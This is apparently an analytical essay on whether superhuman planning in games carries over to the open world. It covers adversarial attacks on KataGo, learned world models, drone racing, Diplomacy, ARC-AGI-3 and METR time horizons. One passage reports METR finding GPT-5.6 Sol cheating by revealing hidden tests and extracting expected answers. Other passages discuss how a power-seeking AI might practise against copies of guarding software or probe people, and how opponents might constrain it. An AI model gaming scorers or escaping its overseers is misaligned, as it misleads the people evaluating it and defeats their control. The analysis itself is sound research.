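ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* adds that the team with ten wins got them in a row, each time by split-pushing, which means attacking several parts of the map at once instead of fighting as a group. A team exactly as good as OpenAI Five would win ten games in a row only once in 1,024 tries. Much more likely, this team had found a strategy that the program handled badly. OpenAI Five's near-perfect record against the public was therefore weak evidence of how it would do against the opponents best prepared to beat it.

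### Why self-play leaves gaps

A program trained by self-play learns only from positions in its own games, and large rings are rare in normal Go. Suppose they decide one self-play game in 10,000. A program that misjudged every ring would lose at most one more game in 10,000 than a program that judged them all correctly, so training would do little to correct the mistake. But an opponent who could create a ring in nine games out of ten would win those nine, however strong the program was on average.

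Self-play can also hide the mistake, because neither side tries to capture a ring that both evaluate as safe. Search offers limited protection because it barely examines moves that the network rates as unnecessary.

In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge on a strategy that nobody can exploit. But KataGo was still exploitable after about 57 million games, when Wang and colleagues attacked it. Both Go teams suggest methods that search for weaknesses more directly, such as AlphaStar's league with its exploiters, or the regret minimisation used in poker. However, early poker programs also had large weaknesses that their successful play hid.

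### A few bugs or an endless supply

A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* says that KataGo may have only a bug or two that more training could remove, or that there may always be another exploit to find. The results so far fall somewhere between these possibilities. Wu points out in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that even the new attacks on the nine-round version and the transformer still rely on rings. The other two tricks, passing early and giving away two stones, work much less well against deep search. So most of the trouble comes from one error, which nobody has managed to remove.

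These results limit the game claim. KataGo is decisively superior to people who play ordinary Go, but not to people who know the ring attack. Although it was the better planner on average, it still lost to much weaker opponents, even when it searched thousands of times more positions than it needed for superhuman play.

However, the attack was hard to discover. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the ring before the adversary found it. Finding it took a million games and unrestricted use of KataGo's network. Defending against a known attack also takes fairly little computation. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders.

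The comparison with people is also one-sided. Nobody can play a million games against an unchanging copy of a human professional, so nobody knows how many strange weaknesses such a search would find. But people can learn from a defeat, whereas KataGo kept losing to the same strategy because it did not learn between games.

### What an opponent in the open world would need

The attack on KataGo depended on having a copy of the program, being able to fail without consequences, and facing an opponent that stayed the same. The AI's developer could meet the first condition by keeping a copy and testing it in many situations. A government could too, if the developer cooperated. Other opponents would probably have to learn from the AI's behaviour, as the Dota 2 teams did, or adapt an attack that worked on a similar system, as Pelrine did.

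The second condition is harder to meet. The adversary lost a huge number of practice games, and the public lost hundreds to OpenAI Five before winning one. People opposing a power-seeking AI might get only a few attempts, and a failed one could warn the AI or leave them unable to try again. They could practise on a copy, but only if it behaved in tests as the original would in the real world.

The third condition would fail if the AI learned from its defeats or retrained itself against known attacks. Tseng and colleagues found that such training stops old attacks much better than new ones, so opponents with a copy of the AI might stay ahead by continuing to search for new attacks, while opponents without a copy might be able to use each attack only once.

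Unlike a Go player, an opponent in the open world could also take away some of the AI's options, for example by closing its accounts or cutting off its computers. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested a similar attack on self-play programs in small games, mostly simplified poker. An adversary that chose which actions to block did 2.2 times as much damage as random blocking in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. Longer training did not help the programs recover. These games are tiny, and the adversary could block actions at will, but the results suggest that a few well-chosen restrictions can do more harm than many arbitrary ones.

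An AI could use the same methods against its opponents. If it obtained a copy of the software guarding a computer system, it could practise against that copy as the adversary practised against KataGo. It couldn't copy the people guarding the system, but it might be able to talk to thousands of similar people and learn which approaches work.

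## Dependence on exact simulators, and learned world models

The adversary that beat KataGo practised against an exact copy of its opponent. Game programs similarly have an exact copy of the game, because its rules make a perfect simulator. A program can try a move, compute exactly where it leads and take it back, any number of times. In the open world, a planner usually has no such simulator and may have to use a world model, which is a simulator learned from data instead of written from known rules.

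### What the rules supply

| The rules supply | Use in search | Use in self-play |
|---|---|---|
| The exact result of every move | Each simulated line reaches the right position | Practice games are the same as real ones |
| Free resets | Every simulation starts again from the current position | A new game can start as soon as one ends |
| Unlimited trials | Thousands of simulations before each move | Millions of games |
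| A list of legal moves | No effort goes into impossible moves | The program never has to discover what is allowed |
| An unambiguous result | Finished lines get an exact score | Every game ends with a correct answer to learn from |

Silver and colleagues explain that AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out the positions that moves led to, and to recognise and score finished games. Its simulations didn't change the actual game, so it could try different moves from the same position. A company can't charge one price for a year, record the profit, and then return to the start of the year to try another.

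A single win or loss at the end of a long game gives little information about which steps were good, and OpenAI Five took about 20,000 steps in a typical game of Dota 2. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) describe also rewarding the program for things like collecting resources, which was important for successful training. They chose these rewards using their own knowledge of the game. Anyone training an AI to run a company would also have to choose such rewards, with less agreement about what counts as winning.

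### Practice at real-world speed

| Program | Training games | Time at real-world speed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3-day version | 4.9 million | 560 years |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day version | 29 million | 3,300 years |
| AlphaZero in chess | 44 million | 5,000 years |
| AlphaStar (January 2019), one agent | up to 10 million | up to 200 years |
| OpenAI Five | about 500 million | 45,000 years |

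The board-game times are estimates that assume an hour per game, which is quick for serious Go. The game counts for AlphaGo Zero appear in McAllester (2020), in *AlphaZero Results*, and in *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, which quotes DeepMind's paper. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) gives the 200 years for AlphaStar. Answering questions online, Vinyals and Silver said this was about 10 million games of ten minutes each, and the maximum for any agent in the league. OpenAI (2019) reports the 45,000 years, and dividing by an average game length of 45 minutes gives the number of games.

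The number of self-play games AlphaZero used to learn Go is uncertain. Yamashita (2019), in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, noticed that the first version of the AlphaZero paper gives 21 million games and the second gives 140 million. At an hour per game, that is either 2,400 or 16,000 years of continuous play.

These programs finished training in days or months because they played many games at once. McAllester calculates that the shorter AlphaGo Zero run fitted about eight years of thinking time into three days by running roughly a thousand games in parallel. OpenAI Five's games ran at half normal speed because Berner and colleagues found that this let them run slightly more than twice as many. The program averaged 250 years of play per day, so at half speed some 180,000 games must have been running at the same time. Outside a simulator, a thousand robots could practise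 in parallel and finish 45,000 years of practice in 45 years, but nobody can run a thousand copies of one election or merger.

Simulated practice also helped when the rules changed. Dota 2's publisher regularly updates the game, and OpenAI Five switched to a new version eight days before its match with the world champions. At its average training speed, it could play about 2,000 years of practice games in that time. An AI in the real world would have to adapt to new laws or new rivals with far less practice.

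However, these methods may have used far more experience than a good planner needs. Someone who played three games of Go a day for 50 years would play about 55,000 games, roughly one ninetieth of the number used in the shorter AlphaGo Zero run. Professionals become very strong after fewer games than that. OpenAI called learning from less experience the next challenge, because so much experience "can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment".

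### Searching inside a learned model

DeepMind's MuZero searches without being given the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced AlphaZero's simulator with a learned model and trained it together with the policy and value predictions. To choose a move, MuZero works as follows:

1. The representation network takes what the program has recently seen, such as the last eight positions in Go or the last 32 screens of a video game. It turns them into a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers.
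2. The search chooses a move to try by nearly the same formula as AlphaZero's.
3. The dynamics network takes the hidden state and the move. It produces a new hidden state and any immediate reward, such as points scored.
4. The prediction network takes the new hidden state and produces a probability for each next move and a value for the situation.
5. The search adds the new state to its tree, updates its averages and starts again from the top.

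MuZero repeats this 800 times per move in board games and 50 times in Atari video games. In Atari, the search also adds up the points earned along the way. Suppose three actions earn 0, 1 and 0 points, and the network predicts another 10 points afterwards. MuZero multiplies rewards by 0.997 for each step of delay, so the sequence is worth 0.997 × 1 + 0.997³ × 10, or about 10.9.

MuZero trains on stretches of recorded games. It converts the first position of each stretch into a hidden state, then feeds the next five moves through the dynamics network. At each step, it compares the predicted reward with the actual one, the predicted value with how the game went, and the predicted move probabilities with those the search produced. It then adjusts all three networks to reduce the differences.

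This procedure doesn't require the hidden state to describe the board or the screen. The model can leave out a video game's scenery if it doesn't affect the score. The model also has no explicit rules about which moves are legal beyond the current position, so the search could in principle try an illegal move further down the tree. The network soon learns to give such moves a low probability, because they never occur in the recorded games.

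MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and was slightly stronger in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested it on 57 Atari games, using a scale on which a human tester scores 100%. Its median score was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier program, which had no model. MuZero outscored R2D2 in 42 of the games.

MuZero's results in Go are stronger evidence for planning with a learned model than its results in Atari. In Go, it trained with about a tenth of a second of search per move, but it continued to improve with up to ten seconds and kept pace with AlphaZero, which searched with the exact rules. Its Atari scores stopped improving beyond about 100 simulations per move and fell slightly with much longer searches. The researchers presume that the model was less accurate in Atari. The policy network also played Atari well with almost no search, so most of those scores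 did not depend on looking ahead during play.

MuZero still needed an exact simulator to learn from. Every training game took place in a program that enforced the rules, reported the result and restarted on demand. MuZero used 20 billion frames for each Atari game, more than ten years of play at normal speed. MuZero Reanalyze, a version that needed less data, repeatedly reran its search on states from old recordings with its newest network to get better training targets. It used 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play, and reached a median human-normalized score of 731%.

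### Practising inside a learned model

Dreamer, another line of programs, uses a learned model mainly to train its policy. The model learns from recorded experience to predict what the program will observe next and what reward it will get. The policy then trains on sequences that the model generates, known as imagined trajectories. During play, the policy chooses actions without searching.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that DreamerV3 was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without recordings of human play or a series of lessons of increasing difficulty. Each Minecraft world is new and random, and a player must make a succession of tools to reach a diamond, which takes an experienced person about 20 minutes. Every DreamerV3 agent found a diamond within 100 million steps of practice, or about 58 days of play at the game's 20 steps per second.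 Several other strong methods got as far as making an iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond.

When the researchers switched off parts of the training, Dreamer turned out to rely mostly on learning to predict its observations, and much less on rewards. MuZero, by contrast, learns only from rewards, results and its own searches. A model that can learn from observations alone can learn from recordings of somebody else playing, as Dreamer 4 does.

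According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Dreamer 4 is the first program to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recorded data. Its world model, which has 2 billion parameters, generates video that responds to the policy's actions, and the policy practises inside that video. Dreamer 4 did much better than an earlier offline program from OpenAI while using a hundredth of the data. It also did better than versions that only imitated the recorded play, so practising in the generated video improved its play beyond what imitation alone achieved.

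| Program | Task | Experience of the real game |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Each Atari game | 20 billion frames (over 10 years) |
| MuZero Reanalyze | Each Atari game | 200 million frames (39 days) |
| DreamerV3 | Minecraft diamonds | Up to 100 million steps (58 days) |
| Dreamer 4 | Minecraft diamonds | Only recordings of other players |

The tasks differ, so the table can't show which method is the most efficient. Dreamer 4, in the last row, differs from the others because it made no trials of its own in the game. It learned from human play, which already contained most of the skills it needed. An AI seeking power would have an enormous record of human behaviour to learn from, but much less data on strategies that nobody has tried.

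### Writing the rules as code

A language model can also write the simulator as a program. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind gave a language model a game's rules in ordinary language and some recorded games. The model wrote Python code that works out the next position, lists the legal moves and detects the end of the game. Ordinary tree search then used that code to choose moves. The model also wrote a rough evaluation function and, for games with hidden information, code to guess what the player couldn't see.

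*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) does the same with smaller language models. For a game like poker, it requires a function that takes what one player has seen and produces a possible full history of the game, including the hidden cards. The search can then examine many such histories.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) repeated the basic experiment with noughts and crosses and Connect Four. All its experiments cost about $2 in total. A language model wrote code to simulate the games and revised it until it predicted every test move correctly. In Connect Four, tree search using this code beat the same model choosing moves directly by 29 games to 1. The opponent was weak by the standards of game programs, but the result shows that a system can play much better by writing a simulator and searching it than by choosing moves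 directly.

This approach needs far less experience than MuZero because the rules come from a description. But it is limited to situations where someone can write an adequate description, and nobody has a rulebook for how a competitor's board will react to a takeover bid. An earlier paper, *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024), notes that it is often hard to capture everything that happens in an environment in code alone.

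### How errors accumulate

If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it predicts 100 steps in a row correctly with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps all correct | 100 steps all correct | 1,000 steps all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

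A model that makes a tenth as many errors can therefore predict about ten times as far ahead. To simulate all 20,000 steps of a Dota 2 game without error nine times out of ten, a model would have to average no more than one error in about 190,000 steps.

A result called the simulation lemma turns this into a bound on how badly a planner can do. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces it to a 2002 paper by Michael Kearns, one of the authors of the sparse-sampling theorem, and Satinder Singh. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives a simple version. Suppose that at every step, the model's probability for any event differs from the true one by at most ε. After *H* steps, the difference is at most

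min(1, *Hε*).

If outcomes have scores between 0 and 1 and the planner scores them correctly, its estimate of any plan's value is wrong by at most the same amount. The plan it chooses can be worse than the best available plan by up to twice that amount, because its estimate may be too high for one and too low for the other. With ε = 0.001 and *H* = 100, the bound on each estimate is 0.1. The planner might rate a plan worth 0.80 at 0.70 and a plan worth 0.61 at 0.71, then choose the second and lose 0.19. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because it covers the full range of scores.

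In the discounted model, where later rewards count for less, the survey gives an error that grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). The total reward at stake also grows with the horizon, so the error as a share of that total grows only in proportion to the horizon. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) proves a tighter limit, which grows less than proportionally with the model's error. The table shows why a tighter limit is possible. At 99% accuracy, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 steps is 63%, while adding up the error rates gives 100%.

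Many researchers limit the accumulation of errors by keeping simulated sequences short, often under ten steps. A planner can combine a short simulation with an evaluation function, as chess programs do. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* goes further, analysing a model that predicts a plan's final value directly. Errors can't grow from step to step in such a model, but its single prediction is much harder to get right.

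*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the accumulation of errors is blamed too much for the failures of model-based methods. In theory, errors accumulate no faster in these methods than in popular model-free ones. The likely cause is that single-step predictions can be much worse than the theory assumes. For example, a model that averages two possible next images may produce a blurred one that could never occur. The next prediction then starts from an input unlike anything in the training data.

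The 37% figure is also too pessimistic for a planner that checks its progress. MuZero searches again from the real position before every move, so a mistake in one search doesn't carry over to the next. Many errors are harmless anyway, such as a wrongly predicted cloud in a driving simulation. Errors do the most damage when a planner must commit to a long plan at the start and can't observe the results along the way.

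### How a planner finds its model's mistakes

The calculation is too optimistic in another respect, because it treats errors as random. Suppose that 100 possible actions are all worth 0.5, and the model rates 99 of them correctly but one at 0.9. An agent that picks at random chooses the overrated action 1% of the time, while a planner that picks the highest-rated action chooses it every time. A planner that considers more actions is also more likely to find such an error. Searching a flawed model therefore resembles training an adversary against KataGo, except that the errors it finds make the planner's own choices worse.

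A code model can fail in the same way. For example, a program for Connect Four might overlook one of the possible diagonal wins. If no test game includes that win, the program passes every test. The search may still steer the game towards a position where the opponent can win along that diagonal, because it treats the position as safe. The subtitle of *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* contrasts a model's accuracy at prediction with its adequacy for play.

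*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) divides the error in a simulated plan's value into two parts. One comes from wrong predictions of how people respond to an action, and the other from earlier errors that leave the simulated people in a different situation from the real ones. If a shop's simulator overestimates how many customers accept a higher price today, its simulation of tomorrow will start with customers who have in fact left. The paper also arrives at a factor of two for the loss from choosing the plan that looks best in the simulator.

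These guarantees require a limit on the error for every plan the planner might choose. Such a limit is hard to obtain because the data usually come from past behaviour, which seldom reached the situations a new plan leads to. The 2022 survey includes a version of the lemma with a separate term for the difference between the plan and the past behaviour, so the guarantee weakens as that difference grows.

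*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that MuZero's model was poor at predicting how well an unfamiliar policy would do, which limited how much planning could improve on the policy it already had. This is understandable, since training doesn't check the predicted positions themselves. The model can predict values correctly and still be wrong about what the program would observe (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

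MuZero's learned model is less accurate for moves that its policy network rates as unlikely, but MuZero still plays well because its search concentrates on the likely ones. This concentration also makes the search less likely to find a good strategy that the program has never used, just as AlphaGo's search neglected Lee Sedol's winning move.

MuZero can correct its model by playing more games. If the search chooses a move because of a mistake in the model, the next game reveals the mistake and becomes training data. DreamerV3 does the same by playing more Minecraft. Dreamer 4 could not do this during training, and neither could an AI with only one chance to carry out a risky plan.

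### Generated environments and robots

In a generated environment such as Dreamer 4's model, a network produces video that responds to actions. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a text description into a scene that a user can explore for a few minutes. Such systems could give programs a wide variety of places to practise without anyone writing a simulator for each. But their memories are short compared with the length of most plans. Dreamer 4's Minecraft model uses the last 192 frames, or about ten seconds at 20 frames per second. A model like that can learn how a tool works, but it may fail to reproduce a building that the player passed a minute ago.

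For robots, the main difficulty has been physical contact. Mind Matters' *Why AI Chess Champs Are Not Taking Over the World* quotes a 2018 Quanta Magazine article in which the roboticist Chelsea Finn explained that simulations failed to capture the details of contact between surfaces, so tasks such as screwing on a bottle cap also required real experience. But OpenAI had trained a system entirely in simulation that could turn a block with a physical robotic hand. In 2025, Meta's V-JEPA 2, a model trained mostly on internet video, learned from less than 62 hours of robot recordings to plan simple movements for a robot arm, such as picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. These tasks are short and the robot can look again after each movement, which keeps most errors from accumulating.

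Barak and Edelman observed in 2022 that reinforcement learning, the kind of trial-and-error training AlphaZero used, had achieved very limited success outside games and other simple settings. Developers have since extended it well beyond games, to training language models in mathematics and programming. This training still relies on some of the same conditions as games, because a computer can check a proof or run a program as often as necessary.

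Systems therefore now depend on exact simulators much less for planning than for training. MuZero showed that a program can plan as effectively in Go with a learned model as with the real rules, so a planner doesn't need exact rules to be superhuman. But it learned that model from a huge number of games in an exact simulator. Dreamer 4 learned without trials of its own, but the game had fixed rules and people had already played it at length. None of these systems had to learn a model of opponents who were adapting to the system's play.

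The need for an exact simulator would hardly hold back a power-seeking AI whose target is software it can copy. But if its plan depends on how a government will respond over several years, it has to rely on a learned model, which it can test only by acting or waiting for events.

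## Trials of planning without an exact simulator

MuZero and Dreamer 4 learned their models from games with fixed rules. Other systems have competed with real aircraft, negotiated with people, explored puzzles without instructions and carried out long pieces of computer work. Each of these trials lacked something that the rules of chess provide, but kept other parts of a closed domain:

| Trial | Missing | Still provided |
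|---|---|---|
| Drone racing | An exact model of flight and of camera errors | A known track, a fixed goal, cheap practice in simulation |
| Table tennis | The same, plus a model of the opponent's shots | Fixed rules, practice in simulation |
| Diplomacy | A model of what people will say and whom they will trust | Exact rules for every move |
| ARC-AGI-3 puzzles | Stated rules and a stated goal | Predictable mechanics, a small set of actions |
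| Long computer tasks | A short list of possible actions | Clear instructions, usually an automatic scorer |

### Drone racing

In drone racing, pilots wear headsets that show video from a camera on the aircraft, and steer it through a series of gates at speeds that can reach 100 km/h or more. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a system that races using only the sensors and computer on board. A small neural network learned to fly by trial and error in a simulation, which rewarded it for moving towards the next gate and keeping that gate in view.

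The simulation was not exact, and a policy trained only in an uncorrected simulation flies badly on a real drone. Kaufmann and colleagues corrected it with a small amount of real data:

1. A first policy flew the real track while external motion-capture cameras recorded the drone's true position and its own sensors recorded what it saw.
2. The researchers modelled the errors in the drone's estimates of its position, which were partly random, and the differences between real and simulated flight, which were mostly repeatable.
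3. They added both kinds of error to the simulation and continued training there.

Swift raced three champions in 2022, after each had practised on the track for a week. It won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. An equal opponent would win at least 15 of 25 races about one time in five, so the results show that Swift was at champion level but not that it was better than the champions. It flew the fastest race, by half a second. Eight of its ten losses involved a collision with a gate or its opponent's drone, and it was slower in the other two.

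Swift was fast partly because it reacts in 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots take about 220, but it also flew tighter turns. In the hardest manoeuvre, the human pilots were faster at the beginning and the end but slower overall. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift optimises over a longer stretch of the track, while people plan at most one gate ahead. They also tested traditional methods that calculate a path in advance. These did as well as Swift or better in an idealised simulation, but their performance collapsed once the simulation included realistic errors. Their plans, which were optimal for the idealised model, then did worse than Swift's approximate policy, which had practised with the errors.

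Swift needed motion capture to correct its simulation, and its vision could fail if the lighting changed. At a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, teams had no external cameras and no control over the venue. The organisers supplied the drones, each with a single camera, and did not let teams measure the track precisely. The winning team from Delft (*MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) dealt with the inaccurate simulation differently, by randomly varying the simulated drone's properties during training, most of them by 40% or more. The policy therefore learned to fly many variants of the drone and could cope with the real one. Real lap times closely matched the simulated ones, but crash rates did not, because the simulation left out errors in the vision system.

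The Delft drone beat three human pilots in a knockout tournament. ADMO's *A2RL X DCL Autonomous Drone Championship advances global expertise*, the organisers' announcement, says it "outpaced" a leading pilot. But the published results give no finishing times for its opponents, or for the drone in the final, so crashes probably decided these races as much as speed did. The drone was clearly fast, finishing its first two rounds in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while human pilots took between 19.14 and 24.07 seconds in their other races. But three races are too few to show how reliably it would win.

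Both systems ignored the other drones. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to race among other drones, using a league of varied opponents and past versions of the policy, as DeepMind did for AlphaStar. In simulation, copies of a policy trained alone nearly always picked the same line, and in four-drone races they had an 85% chance of colliding at the first gate. The league-trained policy then flew real drones without further training. It raced Schaepper, by then a five-time Swiss champion, five times one-on-one and four times with three autonomous drones in the race. An autonomous drone finished first every time. Schaepper was usually behind and took increasing risks to catch up, and on average he completed a little over half of each race.

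This result was more one-sided than Swift's, but the conditions were less equal. Motion capture gave the autonomous drones their own positions and those of every rival, while Schaepper had only his video feed. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) reports that an earlier learned policy also used motion capture when it beat all three of Swift's opponents in time trials. Kaufmann and colleagues call such comparisons unfair.

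### Table tennis

Unlike a racing drone, which can win by flying its own race well, a table tennis player has to respond to shots that an opponent deliberately makes difficult. Sony's table tennis robot, Ace, has a racket on a moving arm and, according to Fortune (2026), nine cameras around the court. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that Ace beat elite players in April 2025 but could not yet beat professionals.

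Between February and April 2026, Ace played eight current or former ranked professionals and won at least one match against seven of them. It won every match against Miyuu Kihara, ranked 26th among women, and Miu Hirano, formerly ranked 5th. It played two men with external umpires present, winning half its matches against one and a third against the other. These are the company's own figures, the matches were best of three games, and five of the nine sessions had no external umpires. Some games ended 11–10, so they can't have required the usual two-point lead. Hirano guessed that Ace could rank in the top ten among women and about 50th among men. That would be remarkable for a robot but well short of decisive superiority over the best human players.

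Sony's simulation combines physical equations for the ball with learned corrections, and the company improved both with data from real matches. It also added professionals' shots to the training. Simulation made practice easy but could not produce realistic professional opponents, and Sony AI acknowledges that Ace has to play progressively stronger people to learn how they play. During matches, Ace varies its choice among nine combinations of aim and spin to be less predictable, for much the same reason that a poker program bluffs at random.

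Drone races and table tennis rallies last seconds, and the system can observe the result of each movement almost at once. They are good evidence that practice in an approximate simulation can be enough, but they involve little long-term planning.

### Negotiation in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control European powers before the First World War. They negotiate in private before each turn, then reveal their moves simultaneously, and they are free to break their promises. A program can calculate exactly what any set of moves will do, but it has no simulator for how a person will respond to an offer.

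Meta's program Cicero, published in 2022, combined a language model with a planner. The planner predicted every player's moves from the board and the conversations so far, then looked for moves that would do well against those predictions without departing too far from how people usually play. That restriction mattered because a program trained purely by self-play can learn conventions that work only with copies of itself. The language model wrote messages to fit the planned moves, and filters discarded many of the bad messages.

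Cicero played 40 anonymous online games against 82 people. Its average score was more than double theirs, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Few of its opponents were top players, turns lasted only five minutes, and people did not know they were playing a program. The result therefore resembles AlphaStar's ladder ranking more than AlphaGo's victories.

It is also unclear how much negotiation contributed. In 2024, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen more games between Cicero and people. They found that Cicero consistently outplayed its opponents through strategy but was limited at persuasion and deception. Cicero is therefore better evidence of planning around predicted human behaviour than of persuasion. In 2025, Alexander Duffy and colleagues built software that lets general language models play the full game without special training.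 The models mostly play each other, though, so this work does not show how well they negotiate with experienced people.

### ARC-AGI-3

Cicero knew the rules of Diplomacy, but ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to experiment to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all of the games. The organisation tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions used by those who completed each level. A system's score depends on both whether it finishes the levels and how efficiently it does so.

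In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that sends the game to the model and passes the model's actions back to the game. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses conversations that become too long to fit. ARC Prize compares models from different companies on the Standard harness because it gives them all the same interface.

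The difference in memory matters more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra still scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off. It also corrects a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported much better results for Sol with similar memory features. Astra's higher score is still informative about planning, since people also remember what they were thinking a minute ago, but it can't show how far Astra is ahead of models tested without such features.

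On the Provider Adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. The human players were ordinary people seeing a puzzle for the first time, not experts, so the result can't establish decisive superiority.

While solving the games, Astra wrote compact notes on where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take next. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to find routes through a maze with guards. It then wrote others to handle combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened. Earlier language models wrote simulators from a description of the rules, but Astra had to work out the rules by playing.

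AlphaZero became strong by searching one game millions of times, while Astra and the other general models in these trials learned from huge amounts of text and then from practice on many kinds of problem. Exact planning is as intractable for them as for AlphaZero, so their success supports the view that approximate planning is enough for many purposes. It is weaker evidence that the methods that won at chess transfer to other settings, because these models aren't extensions of a chess program. The racing drones and Ace use methods closer to those of the game programs.

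### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the computer tasks that a model can complete, where length is the time people need rather than the time the model works. It gives the model tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and mostly pays skilled people to do the same tasks while being timed. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the model's chance of success on this curve is 50% and 80%.

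The time horizon depends heavily on the required reliability. Suppose that the odds of success halve whenever a task doubles in length, and that the 50% horizon is eight hours. The odds are then 2 to 1 at four hours and 4 to 1 at two hours, so the 80% horizon is two hours. The 99% horizon would be about five minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

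*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, gave OpenAI's o3 a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes and found that the best horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up. According to Ajeya Cotra of METR in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. But the 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which Cotra attributes to the suite having few very long tasks, many with guessed rather than measured human times. METR (2026) counted only 31 tasks of eight hours or more among the suite's 228.

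When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite. Lower values are uncertain too. In a March analysis, METR (2026) estimated that the best models' 50% horizons might need to be reduced by about 30% to correct for errors in the human times, though it could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%. The same errors probably made the 80% horizons somewhat too short.

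The horizons also apply only to the kind of task measured. METR (2026) notes that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that required operating a computer by sight, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a 2025 model, had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

The UK AI Security Institute uses one long task, a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, each of which depends on earlier ones. In April 2026, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and 22 steps on average. If the steps were independent and allowed only one try each, completing the whole chain 30% of the time would require a success rate of about 96% per step. But the model could retry after a failure without being noticed, because the simulated network had no defenders.

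### Automatic scorers and real work

A chess program's search always counts a checkmate as a win, but an automatic scorer for a computer task can contain mistakes. A capable model may find them, much as a planner finds the actions that a faulty world model overrates. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, Sol put code into its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Sol's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts.

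Many useful tasks have no automatic scorer. METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that performance on checkable tasks kept improving exponentially but models did worse where success required judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

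Real work is probably harder than the benchmark tasks as well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that the METR chart greatly exaggerates what AI can do in practice and that the gap is growing. The first claim is persuasive as a warning about how people read the chart, since in October OpenAI's agents had an even chance of success only on tasks of around two or three hours, far below the 12 hours measured for Opus 4.6 in February. However, the hours are not equivalent, because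 METR times people who are new to the task, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code and can do more in an hour. The success rate for the longer tasks also nearly tripled in seven months, which is not evidence of a plateau.

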